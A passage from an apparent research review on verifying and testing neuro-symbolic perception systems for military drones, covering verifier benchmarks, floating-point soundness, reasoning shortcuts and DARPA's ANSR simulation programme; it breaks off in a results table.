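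The oldest problem set concerns ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Because these inputs have a plain meaning, engineers could write real requirements, such as that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks of whether a network met a requirement originally took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

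At the other end of the scale is VGG-16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. But the same tool proved only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers, a newer type of network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The designers of that set had removed the pictures that were easy to prove or easy to attack, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the number of parameters alone is clearly a poor guide to difficulty. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers elsewhere, and this set is poorly suited to exposing false proofs.)

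The task closest to the drone's used a cut-down object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that at least one output box would still identify the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 pictures.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. For one standard set of small photos, Ladner and colleagues list a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. A counterpart trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%. An army that required a wider proven margin might therefore get a detector that misses more hospitals.

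Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers penalised 8 of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample, including the winner once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The second-placed tool, which two researchers had built in two months using an AI coding tool, had no penalties. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the verifier also produces a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such certificates eventually.

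### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers model a network as if it computed with real numbers. The chip in a drone computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. So 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 comes to 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the chip, the software and the number of pictures processed at once.

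Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier's result can be correct for a network computed with exact real numbers but wrong for the network in use. They built networks that work normally on some computers and give wrong answers on others. Every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour in at least some of these networks.

Those networks were malicious by design. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones, using a fast type of check. It relies on a number L that limits how quickly the network's preference for one label over another can change as the picture changes. The check certifies a picture if

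margin > L × ε

where the margin is the lead of the winning label over its nearest rival. For three normally trained image networks, a search at the usual values of ε found no test picture whose certificate was false. Then Murray altered the weights so as to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit reader still got 98.33% of test images right, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000. The search proved 24 of those certificates false. For a network that classifies colour photos it was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates, and a better search might have found more.

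Murray's solution requires the margin to exceed L × ε by enough to cover the worst possible rounding. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per picture. It rejected few valid certificates, except on the colour photos, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates.

Rounding therefore seems a small risk to an army in a detector it trained itself, and a more serious one in a detector from a supplier it does not trust. In either case, the army should verify the version that will run on the drone, because compressing the detector to whole-number arithmetic to fit the drone's chip changes the network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this compression can remove some of the rounding problems but requires different verification methods.

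### Bounds through the network and the rules together

The work described so far concerns only the neural component. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) extends interval propagation to systems in which a network outputs a probability for each concept and rules then combine the probabilities. Earlier researchers had verified networks joined to control logic, in one case for several agents at once, but they used exact solvers and did not address probabilistic reasoning.

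Their main example is a self-driving car with two networks that look at the same dashcam picture. One gives the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. The other chooses between accelerating and braking, with probabilities that add up to 1. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Five combinations satisfy it. Braking is allowed in all four combinations of light and car, and accelerating only when there is neither. Adding up the probabilities gives

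p = (1 − car)(1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

p is 0.724 when car is 0.8, red light is 0.6, brake is 0.7 and accelerate is 0.3. Listing the combinations by hand is impractical for a longer rule, so knowledge compilation converts the rule in advance into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions, subtractions and multiplications that computes p. Because a neural network consists of much the same operations, Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the network's output and run an ordinary verifier on the combined system.

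Suppose small changes to the picture can move car between 0.7 and 0.9, red light between 0.5 and 0.7, brake between 0.6 and 0.8, and accelerate between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest value that interval arithmetic allows is

(1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.7) × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606

This combines accelerate at 0.2 with brake at 0.6, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. Replacing accelerate with 1 − brake gives the exact minimum, 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.612. For the maximum, interval arithmetic gives 0.86 instead of 0.83. The relaxed range is safe to rely on because it always contains the exact one. Manginas and colleagues count a picture as robust if p stays above 0.5, and the relaxed minimum of 0.606 proves that it does. The method would fail to prove a true property only if the threshold lay between the two minimums, for example at 0.61.

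Computing the exact answer can require a very large search. The formula is linear in each probability taken separately, so its extremes occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n probabilities, there are up to 2^n such corners to search. Without a compiled rule, finding p at even one corner means adding up the weights of all the combinations that satisfy the rule, a counting problem in a class called #P. Manginas and colleagues prove that the full task is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as any search in which checking each candidate requires solving a counting problem. Compiling the rule does the counting once, beforehand, but an NP-hard search remains for each picture. Interval arithmetic replaces that search with a single pass through the circuit.

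They tested what this saves, and what it loses, on DeepProbLog's task of adding handwritten digits. The network reads each digit with 98% accuracy, and the circuit grows with the number of digits. They compared their method with a hybrid that uses the same intervals for the network but an exact solver for the rules. With ε = 0.001, the results were these:

| Digits in the sum | Proved robust, intervals throughout | Proved robust, exact solver for the rules |
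|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

So the loose treatment of the rules lost at most 1.64 percentage points. The exact solver soon became impractical. With ε = 0.01 and five digits, it did not finish any case in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, averaged 314 seconds per picture on the digit reader alone, several orders of magnitude longer than the new method took on the whole system.

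The fall from 91% to about 77% mostly reflects the number of digits, not the rules. If the method could prove each digit robust 95.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on both digits of a pair 90.6% of the time and on all five digits of a longer sum 78.1% of the time. The success rate would fall in the same way for a military rule that depends on many concepts.

The driving experiment was closer to real use. Manginas and colleagues took 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, at 240 by 320 pixels, and trained two networks that were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Each proof took about 0.09 seconds. They could prove 96.8% of the test pictures robust at ε = 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001.

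Those are very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004. Even the largest region tested allows changes of only a quarter of that. Each proof covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but unless the software rescales the picture, such a camera could record only the original. The networks may still be correct at ε = 0.001, since the zero could result from intervals that are too wide. The exact solver gave nearly the same results here, so the problem is in the networks. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training for provability, both of which the competition entrants already use.

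### The embedding gap

The drone's rule is about hospitals and metres. Its network takes in a long list of numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and puts out another list. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the one with proofs about the other. They divide the proof that a whole program is safe into three steps:

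1. If the learned part meets a certain requirement, stated in metres, the program is safe.
2. If the network meets a matching requirement in its own units, then the learned part, including the conversions into and out of those units, meets the requirement in metres.
3. The actual network meets the requirement in its own units.

The first step suits a proof assistant, a program that checks each line of a proof written by a person. The third suits automatic verifiers such as those in the competition. Neither kind of tool handles the second step well. Engineers also have to write the same requirement separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and can rely only on their own judgement that the three versions agree.

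Vehicle is a language in which engineers write the specification only once. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A small neural network receives the last two readings of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts its sideways speed. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

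Let x be the current reading, y the previous one and c the network's correction. The requirement is that whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y is roughly where the car will be next if it carries on as before, and c shifts it from there. The error in x counts twice, which makes 0.5 metres, the error in y adds 0.25, and the wind can add 1. Subtracting these from the 3 metres between the centre and the edge leaves the 1.25.

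Vehicle produces three outputs from this statement and the formula (x + 4)/8, which rescales the readings. The first is a training loss that grows with the size of the violation, though training with it does not guarantee that the network meets the requirement. The second is a pair of queries for Marabou, which searches for inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 that make the output too high or too low. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the requirement. If either does, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. The third is a statement for the proof assistant Agda, where a proof by induction over time steps shows that the car stays on the road however long it drives.

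Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof.

The result is much stronger than a robustness proof around single pictures, because it covers every permitted reading and sequence of gusts. Daggitt and colleagues admit that it is a toy example. Vehicle treats the network's arithmetic as exact, and Agda accepts Vehicle's report that Marabou succeeded without checking it. They add that the method does not transfer easily to computer vision, where nobody can define correctness clearly, and they see it as a complement to statistical guarantees about networks that act as sensors. For the drone, that would again mean a proof for the 500-metre rule and statistics for the detector.

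### What the proof leaves out

A proof shows that a system meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Suppose the light is red, but the first network gives a red light a probability of zero, no car is in front, and the second network accelerates. The formula for the driving rule then gives p = 1, and the proof may well succeed for every nearby picture. It would show only that the two networks' outputs remain consistent with each other. A network can even learn to satisfy its rules while assigning the wrong meanings to the concepts, an error known as a reasoning shortcut.

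The proof also does not establish whether the scenes a system meets lie inside the region it covers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training picture. Snow on a hospital's roof changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the picture lies far outside any such region, although a person would still recognise the building.

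Some researchers define regions by physical changes instead. One problem set in the 2026 competition covers indoor camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 of its cases. The same approach might work for snow, but the proof would cover the snow that the second network generates, which somebody would have to compare with real snow.

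A drone with enough computing power could run the check on each new frame in flight, so nobody would have to guess in advance what it will see. The check takes 0.09 seconds per picture on a large server, which makes this plausible. A pass would mean that slightly different pixels would have produced the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong, for example if the detector had mistaken a hospital for a barn.

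## Laboratory experiments on whether learned symbols mean what the rules assume

A proof about the drone's rules assumes that the network outputs "hospital" when a hospital is in the camera's view. Researchers have tested this assumption on handwritten digits, coloured shapes and dashcam pictures. The assumption often fails, sometimes in systems whose final answers are nearly all correct.

### A swap that training cannot detect

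In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Engineers train its network on pictures labelled only with the correct action, "stop" or "go", because labelling the lights and pedestrians themselves is expensive. The network could learn to report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, and the car would still choose the correct action.

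| On the road | Network reports | Action under the training rule | Action in an emergency, with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop (should go) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (should stop) |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Under the training rule, the car acts correctly in all four situations. More pictures would not help, because the table already contains every combination. Then somebody installs the software in an ambulance and adds a rule that an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is present. The ambulance waits at red lights on empty roads and drives at pedestrians.

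This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gets its labels right and satisfies its rules but gives concepts the wrong meaning. Reasoning shortcuts matter most when rules change after training, as military orders do. Suppose the army trains the search drone from recorded flight decisions, under a rule to stay 500 metres from hospitals and anti-aircraft guns. A network that confuses the two will still make the right flight decisions, because the rule treats them the same way. If a commander later allows drones to approach guns to photograph them, the rule takes only one line to edit, but the edit will send the drones to hospitals instead.

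A shortcut also makes the system's records misleading to investigators. The car's log would show that it stopped for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian.

The problem arises when developers train a system only on final decisions to save the work of labelling concepts. If the army instead trains its detector on pictures that people have labelled "hospital" and "gun", the detector may still miss hospitals, but training penalises it for swapping them with guns.

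### The definition, and how to count shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a remapping of concepts. Slightly simplified, the definition has four steps:

1. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, such as "no red light, one pedestrian".
2. Let α(g) be what the network reports for scenes with those true concepts. A perfect network has α(g) = g for every g.
3. Let β(g) be the action that the rules give for the concepts g.
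4. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if a network of the chosen design can learn it, if α(g) differs from g for at least one g, and if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The equation means that the faulty network leads to the same decisions as a perfect one on all the training data. The training objective depends only on those decisions, so both networks reach its best possible value, and training does not favour the correct one.

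The number of shortcuts can be large. In the driving example, "nothing" must map to "nothing", since no other combination allows the car to go. Each of the three combinations that require a stop can map to any of those three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings, one correct and 26 shortcuts. If the rule listed a third hazard, seven combinations would require a stop, and the number of shortcuts would be 7^7 − 1 = 823,542.

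Those figures assume a network flexible enough to learn any remapping. A more restricted design can learn fewer. For example, when the label shows only whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads both bits together can learn 15 shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, it can learn only one, in which it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The count also depends on the rules, the training data and the training objective, all of which a builder can adjust along with the network's design.

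For common systems that combine probabilities with logic, a count of zero guarantees that any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. This theorem assumes unlimited data and scenes in which the true concepts are never ambiguous, so it excludes much of what a drone sees through haze.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Researchers noticed such errors as early as 2018. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, credit the first systematic account to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, a 2023 paper by Emanuele Marconato and three colleagues. That paper introduced the counting method and showed that systems trained on real dashcam pictures could choose actions accurately while confusing pedestrians with red lights. In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench,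 a suite of arithmetic, visual-logic and driving tasks for studying the problem. It includes a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows.

One of its tasks, MNIST-EvenOdd, is small enough to work through by hand. The system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns from their sum. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs, and they never mix an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs, ignoring order, are

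0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

A network that reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3 gets all four sums right. But it would output 12 instead of 2 for the unfamiliar pair 0 and 2. The even digits allow six consistent readings, one of them correct. The odd digits also allow six, which makes 36 combinations. Excluding the one that is correct for every digit leaves the 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues count.

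In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained several neuro-symbolic systems on this task, ten times each. They put the number of shortcuts at 49. One system used semantic loss, a training penalty for outputs that break the rules. It got 99% of the sums right but 8% of the digits, which is slightly worse than guessing. DeepProbLog, which Renkhoff and colleagues found the easiest system to check, got 87% of the sums right and also 8% of the digits.

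Accuracy can be high even when a system does well only on common concepts, so researchers also report an F1 score. For each concept, F1 combines the share of the network's reports that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Averaging these scores over all concepts gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. DeepProbLog's average F1 score was 94% on sums and 4% on digits.

Another measure, concept collapse, shows whether the network merges different concepts. If there are m possible values and the network only ever uses p of them, collapse is 1 − p/m. DeepProbLog's collapse was 0.67, so on average it used only about three of the ten digits. Swapping concepts without merging them gives zero collapse, so this measure would not detect the error in the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. A confusion matrix, which tabulates true concepts against reported ones, would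 show the swap.

All these measures require labels for the concepts in the test pictures. Without labels, a tester can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If the networks make the same decisions but assign different concepts to the same picture, the task allows shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### One labelled picture per concept

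Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to prevent shortcuts with very few labels. In their method, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which works as a position on a map with many dimensions. The average position of the labelled pictures of a concept is its prototype. The system then assigns a new picture to concepts by distance:

probability of concept c ∝ exp(−(distance to prototype of c)²)

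Training on the pictures without concept labels still pushes the system towards correct sums, but each adjustment now depends on how close the picture lies to the labelled examples. A network with an ordinary output layer makes no such comparison when it learns from these pictures.

With one labelled picture of each digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%. The labels alone don't explain the rise, because when the researchers first trained an ordinary network on the same ten pictures, plus more than 150 altered copies, its F1 was only 55%. With the same method, the semantic-loss system became better at recognising digits, but its F1 on the sums fell from 99% to 74%.

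On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 25% to 94% with nine labelled pictures. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts because the original system had answered only 50% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so it had failed to learn the task rather than learned a shortcut in the strict sense. Ordinary training on the labelled pictures and altered copies also reached 91%, so the prototypes can account for little of the gain.

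The third test used BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam pictures with four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person". The researchers labelled 126 pictures. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose only from 8% to 16%, and the spread between runs was about as large as either figure. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network merged fewer concepts. But its accuracy in choosing actions fell from 77% to 63%, and an army could not use a detector with either set of scores.

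In theory, the method needs only one labelled example per concept to remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence would, provided three assumptions hold: each picture determines its concepts, the concepts determine the label under the rules, and pictures of the same concept lie closest to a single prototype. Handwritten digits come close to satisfying all three. But a hospital may be a concrete block, a row of tents or a requisitioned school, and there is no obvious reason why a network would place pictures of these close together. Performance also drops when concepts have no labelled example. On Kand-Logic, concept F1 fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled picture, and to 42% when two had none.

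### Checking the rules before training

A builder can look for shortcuts before training anything. Takemura and colleagues treat the search as a puzzle in which each network output must receive a meaning and the rules limit the choice. In their smallest example, outputs n0 to n3 should mean the digits 0 to 3, and the rules are

n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3

The intended meanings satisfy both rules, but so do seven other assignments that use each digit once, including one that only swaps 1 and 2.

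The algorithm first confirms that the intended assignment obeys the rules. It then excludes that assignment and uses a logic solver to search for another that obeys them. If the solver finds none, the rules allow only the intended meanings. If it finds one (a shortcut), a repair procedure picks an output on which the two assignments differ, pins that output to its intended meaning and searches again. In the example, pinning n1 to 1 leaves two assignments, and pinning n0 to 0 leaves only the correct one.

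Testing only swaps between pairs of meanings would be simpler, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but shifting all three along by one breaks none, so a network can satisfy every rule and still have all three meanings wrong.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A given shortcut can be checked quickly, but showing that none exists is, in the worst case, as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method is always fast. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The solver took about half a second or less on each of eight rsbench tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

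| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each meaning once | Pins in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of random attempts |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
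| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | No repair found |

The arithmetic rules fix most of the symbols' meanings, and one or two pins fix the rest. The driving rules fix almost nothing, so BDD-OIA needed 21 pins for 21 concepts, which amounts to specifying every meaning separately. Military rules of the form "keep away if any of these is present" look more like the driving rules than like addition.

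The driving figures need some caution. For the last four tasks in the table, the researchers used between two and eight invented examples instead of the full training data, and more examples can only remove shortcuts. They also analysed the rules without training any networks, so the table shows what a network could learn but not what it would learn. A pin is only a line of logic, and somebody probably has to supply labelled pictures to make a real network obey it.

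### What the remedies cost and guarantee

| Remedy | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People to label objects in the training pictures | Correct concepts, if the labels cover every combination or the network reads each object separately |
| Prototypes | A few labelled pictures of each concept | As much as full labelling, if the pictures of each concept cluster together |
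| More rules or selected examples | An expert who can find the ambiguity | Correct concepts after ideal training, if no shortcut remains |
| Uncertainty estimates | Several trained networks, or a more elaborate one | No correction, only a warning about doubtful concepts |
| Conformal sets | Labelled pictures from the conditions of use | A list that contains the true concepts at a chosen average rate |

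Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but a flexible network could fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get the others wrong, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations. Labelling only some of the concepts can achieve little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 1%. It was also 1% when they used no labels but encouraged the network to use all ten digits. With both methods together, it was 96% for DeepProbLog but only 31% for the semantic-loss system.

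Adding a rule takes much less work when a suitable one is available. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light, so the training data must include such scenes. The rules of addition cannot be changed this way, because the result would no longer be addition. Well-chosen examples can fix the meanings of the digits instead. A system that has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can misread all four digits. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

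Uncertainty estimates can help even if shortcuts may remain. BEARS, a method from 2024, combines several networks in the hope that they will have learned different shortcuts. If half report a red light and half a pedestrian, the system can still stop the car and show the operator that the reason is uncertain. Many neuro-symbolic systems cannot represent this uncertainty correctly because they treat concepts as independent. If the red light and the pedestrian each have an independent 50% chance of being present, there is a 25% chance that neither is, and so that the car should go. Training penalises that answer, which pushes the network towards false confidence in one of the two concepts.

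A conformal set is a list of possible answers with a statistical guarantee of containing the true one. The method sets a threshold using the probabilities the system gave to the true answers on a labelled calibration sample, then lists every answer above that threshold for each new picture. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) makes one list for concepts and one for labels, then deletes any entry that the rules cannot match with an entry on the other list. If each original list contains the truth at least 90% of the time and the rules are correct, each shortened list contains it at least 80% of the time.

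On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's best guess had both digits right 13% of the time. An earlier conformal method listed all 100 possible pairs, while the new one listed 12 on average and included the correct pair 90% of the time. Most of that improvement seems to come from arithmetic, because the list of sums had 1.55 entries on average and a sum such as 6, 10 or 12 has seven to nine possible pairs, which already makes about 12. The network contributed almost nothing about which digit was which. For a drone, the equivalent output would be "hospital or gun". That would accurately reflect the uncertainty and might prompt an operator to look again, but it would not settle whether the drone should approach.

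The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the calibration pictures and the new ones come from the same source. Bortolotti and colleagues add that the computation becomes a bottleneck for very large sets of concepts, as in BDD-OIA.

### From benchmarks to fielded perception

The digit experiments show that a network can make correct decisions and obey the rules without having learned the right concepts. One such network is enough to refute the general claim that those two results show the concepts are right. The same reasoning applies to military systems, so a supplier who offers only those two results has left open whether its system has learned the right concepts.

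The experiments cannot show how often the fault occurs in the field, which Marconato and colleagues write is difficult to gauge. MNIST-EvenOdd was designed to provoke shortcuts by withholding 84 of the 100 pairs, so its failure rates are little evidence of how a carefully trained detector would perform. Success on digits does not carry over easily either. Marconato and colleagues list concept labels and prototypes as preventing shortcuts on digits and simple shapes but not on BDD-OIA.

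Even the BDD-OIA results are hard to interpret, because the dataset's labels are flawed. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two pictures of people crossing in front of the car. The picture in which the people are the reason for stopping has the label "person", but the one in which the light is also red does not. The benchmark would mark a network wrong for correctly reporting the pedestrians in the second picture. Its label therefore means something like "a person who made the driver stop", which is not what a rule about pedestrians assumes. Only 116 of the 16,080 training pictures have the label. Some pictures are labelled both "move forward" and "stop".

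Someone testing the search drone could avoid much of this by writing down what "hospital" means before anyone labels a picture, then scoring the detector's concepts directly. A consistent swap would show up in the first few pictures. The tester would have to repeat this for every concept that a future rule might treat differently, including concepts that today's rules treat alike.

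## Simulated missions and adversarial testing

Scoring the detector's concepts shows whether the search drone can recognise a hospital, but its ability to search a valley also depends on the planner, the aircraft and the order in which things come into view. The cheapest way to test all of these together is to run the drone's software in a simulated world. Simulation also provides an oracle for many questions, since the simulator records where it put each object, such as a truck under the trees.

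### DARPA's test of the idea

DARPA's ANSR programme is the main military attempt to find out whether neuro-symbolic systems deserve more trust than purely learned ones. In its call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA attributes several weaknesses of machine learning to networks' inability to take in background knowledge and to training that treats each dataset as unrelated to the others, although real observations often share an underlying cause. DARPA hypothesises that hybrids that acquire symbolic knowledge and reason with it will cope better with new situations, and that evidence about them will be easier to gather.

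DARPA cited two early results as grounds for confidence. In one, a system learned a control policy as a small, checkable program, which stayed crash-free in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, raising accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

The programme calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions. It must be robust to adversarial changes and to changes that make sense in its domain, such as different vehicles in a street. It must have an assurance framework that produces and analyses varied evidence about safety and risk. It must also be predictable with respect to a specification and to models of its fitness for the task.

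ANSR's guiding mission resembles the search drone's. A soldier marks an area of a city, and an aircraft searches it without further help. The aircraft works out who is friendly, hostile or neutral and which routes are safe. It also carries an "effects payload", whose use a human supervises. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and named the teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

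| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and architectures | Build the hybrid systems | UCLA, Central Florida, SRI, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Specification and assurance | Prove what they can and estimate the remaining risk | SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Platforms and demonstration | Supply the missions, simulator and aircraft | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
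| Assurance assays and evaluation | Attack the assurance claims and measure performance | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

The evaluator, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, does no assurance work and builds no algorithms. This independence matters because every assurance team also builds algorithms. The laboratory acts as a red team, attacking the systems on the sponsor's behalf. It had little established practice to follow. In slides for a later programme, DARPA (2025) lists the phases of cyber red-teaming in Defense Department testing and states that AI security has no equivalent.

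ANSR's red team changes the meaning of a scene, for example by altering which things move through it and how, and measures how much performance drops. The target is a drop of less than 5%. These changes to the scene are far larger than the tiny pixel changes that verifiers can currently cover.

If the 5% means percentage points, estimating the loss to within 5 points either way takes about 740 independent missions in ordinary scenes and another 740 in altered ones, for a system that succeeds in 60% of ordinary missions. A small loss also doesn't prove that a system is good, because one that succeeds in only 10% of ordinary missions can lose at most 10 points. DARPA separately aims for an order-of-magnitude improvement over current baselines.

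The plan has three phases. Phase 1 lasts 18 months and tests the parts in gaming environments. One group of experiments tests manoeuvres while assuming perfect perception, and another tests perception while a human guides the aircraft. A third tests how well the system assembles its picture of the area, assuming perfect perception and using human guidance. Phase 2 lasts 15 months and joins the parts into a complete simulated mission. Phase 3 also lasts 15 months and ends with live exercises at military sites, followed by reviews and feedback from soldiers.

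This order makes it easier to locate a fault in one part, but Phase 1 cannot reveal faults that arise only when both real parts interact. For example, the drone's shuttling near a hospital might never occur if a perfect substitute replaced either the detector or the planner.

### How HAMERITT builds a mission

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the programme's simulator, which STR and Microsoft built. HAMERITT generates two files for each mission. One contains what the aircraft may know in advance, and the other specifies the position and movement of every simulated object, the weather and the aircraft's sensors.

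The first file starts with an area of interest, a polygon on the map where the target should be. The aircraft may fly outside this area, but any flight path that crosses a keep-out zone counts as a violation. Both types of area can apply for a limited time. A designer who knows that a target car will drive down a certain street can close that street to the aircraft while the car is there, which forces the aircraft to look for the car elsewhere.

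The file also divides the area into smaller regions and gives each a prior probability of containing the target. A planner can use these probabilities to decide where to look first and how often to return. The file also describes the target's surroundings with a short list of relations, such as "next to", "in front of" and "right of". For example, a white garage with one door might be listed as being to the right of the target car. If the aircraft finds four cars of the same make and colour, it can use the garage to choose between them.

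The second file makes the mission harder by adding snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage or camera noise, or by changing the time of day. Light snow can hide a car's true colour, so a detector that relies on colour may pick the wrong car. For ANSR's first evaluation, HAMERITT supplied more than 9,000 variations of its search missions.

All 9,000 missions took place in one suburban neighbourhood, so they are much less varied than missions in different places would be. The keep-out zones are also easier to respect than the drone's hospital rule, because HAMERITT gives the aircraft the zones' coordinates, whereas the drone has to recognise each hospital itself. A perfect record on keep-out zones would therefore be evidence about the planner, but would not show whether the detector can find a hazard that is missing from the map.

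### A search system and its parts

A Monash University team in ANSR tested its own search system on HAMERITT missions (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024, *NEUSIS*). A simulated drone had five minutes to find several cars in an area 500 metres square, using short descriptions such as "red SUV". The designers could add decoys that matched a description but stood outside the area of interest. A find counted if the drone reported the car within 5 metres of its true position.

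NEUSIS has three parts. The perception part uses neural networks and code written by a language model to locate cars and identify their type and colour. The symbolic world model combines sightings over time and rejects impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. The planner selects which areas to visit, in what order and for how long. The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural detector, with Fields2Cover, a route planner developed for farm vehicles.

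NEUSIS found 61.8% of the targets and the baseline 29.6%. Cai and colleagues also swapped the parts one at a time:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 of final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| NEUSIS | Baseline | No | 31.7% | 6.2% |
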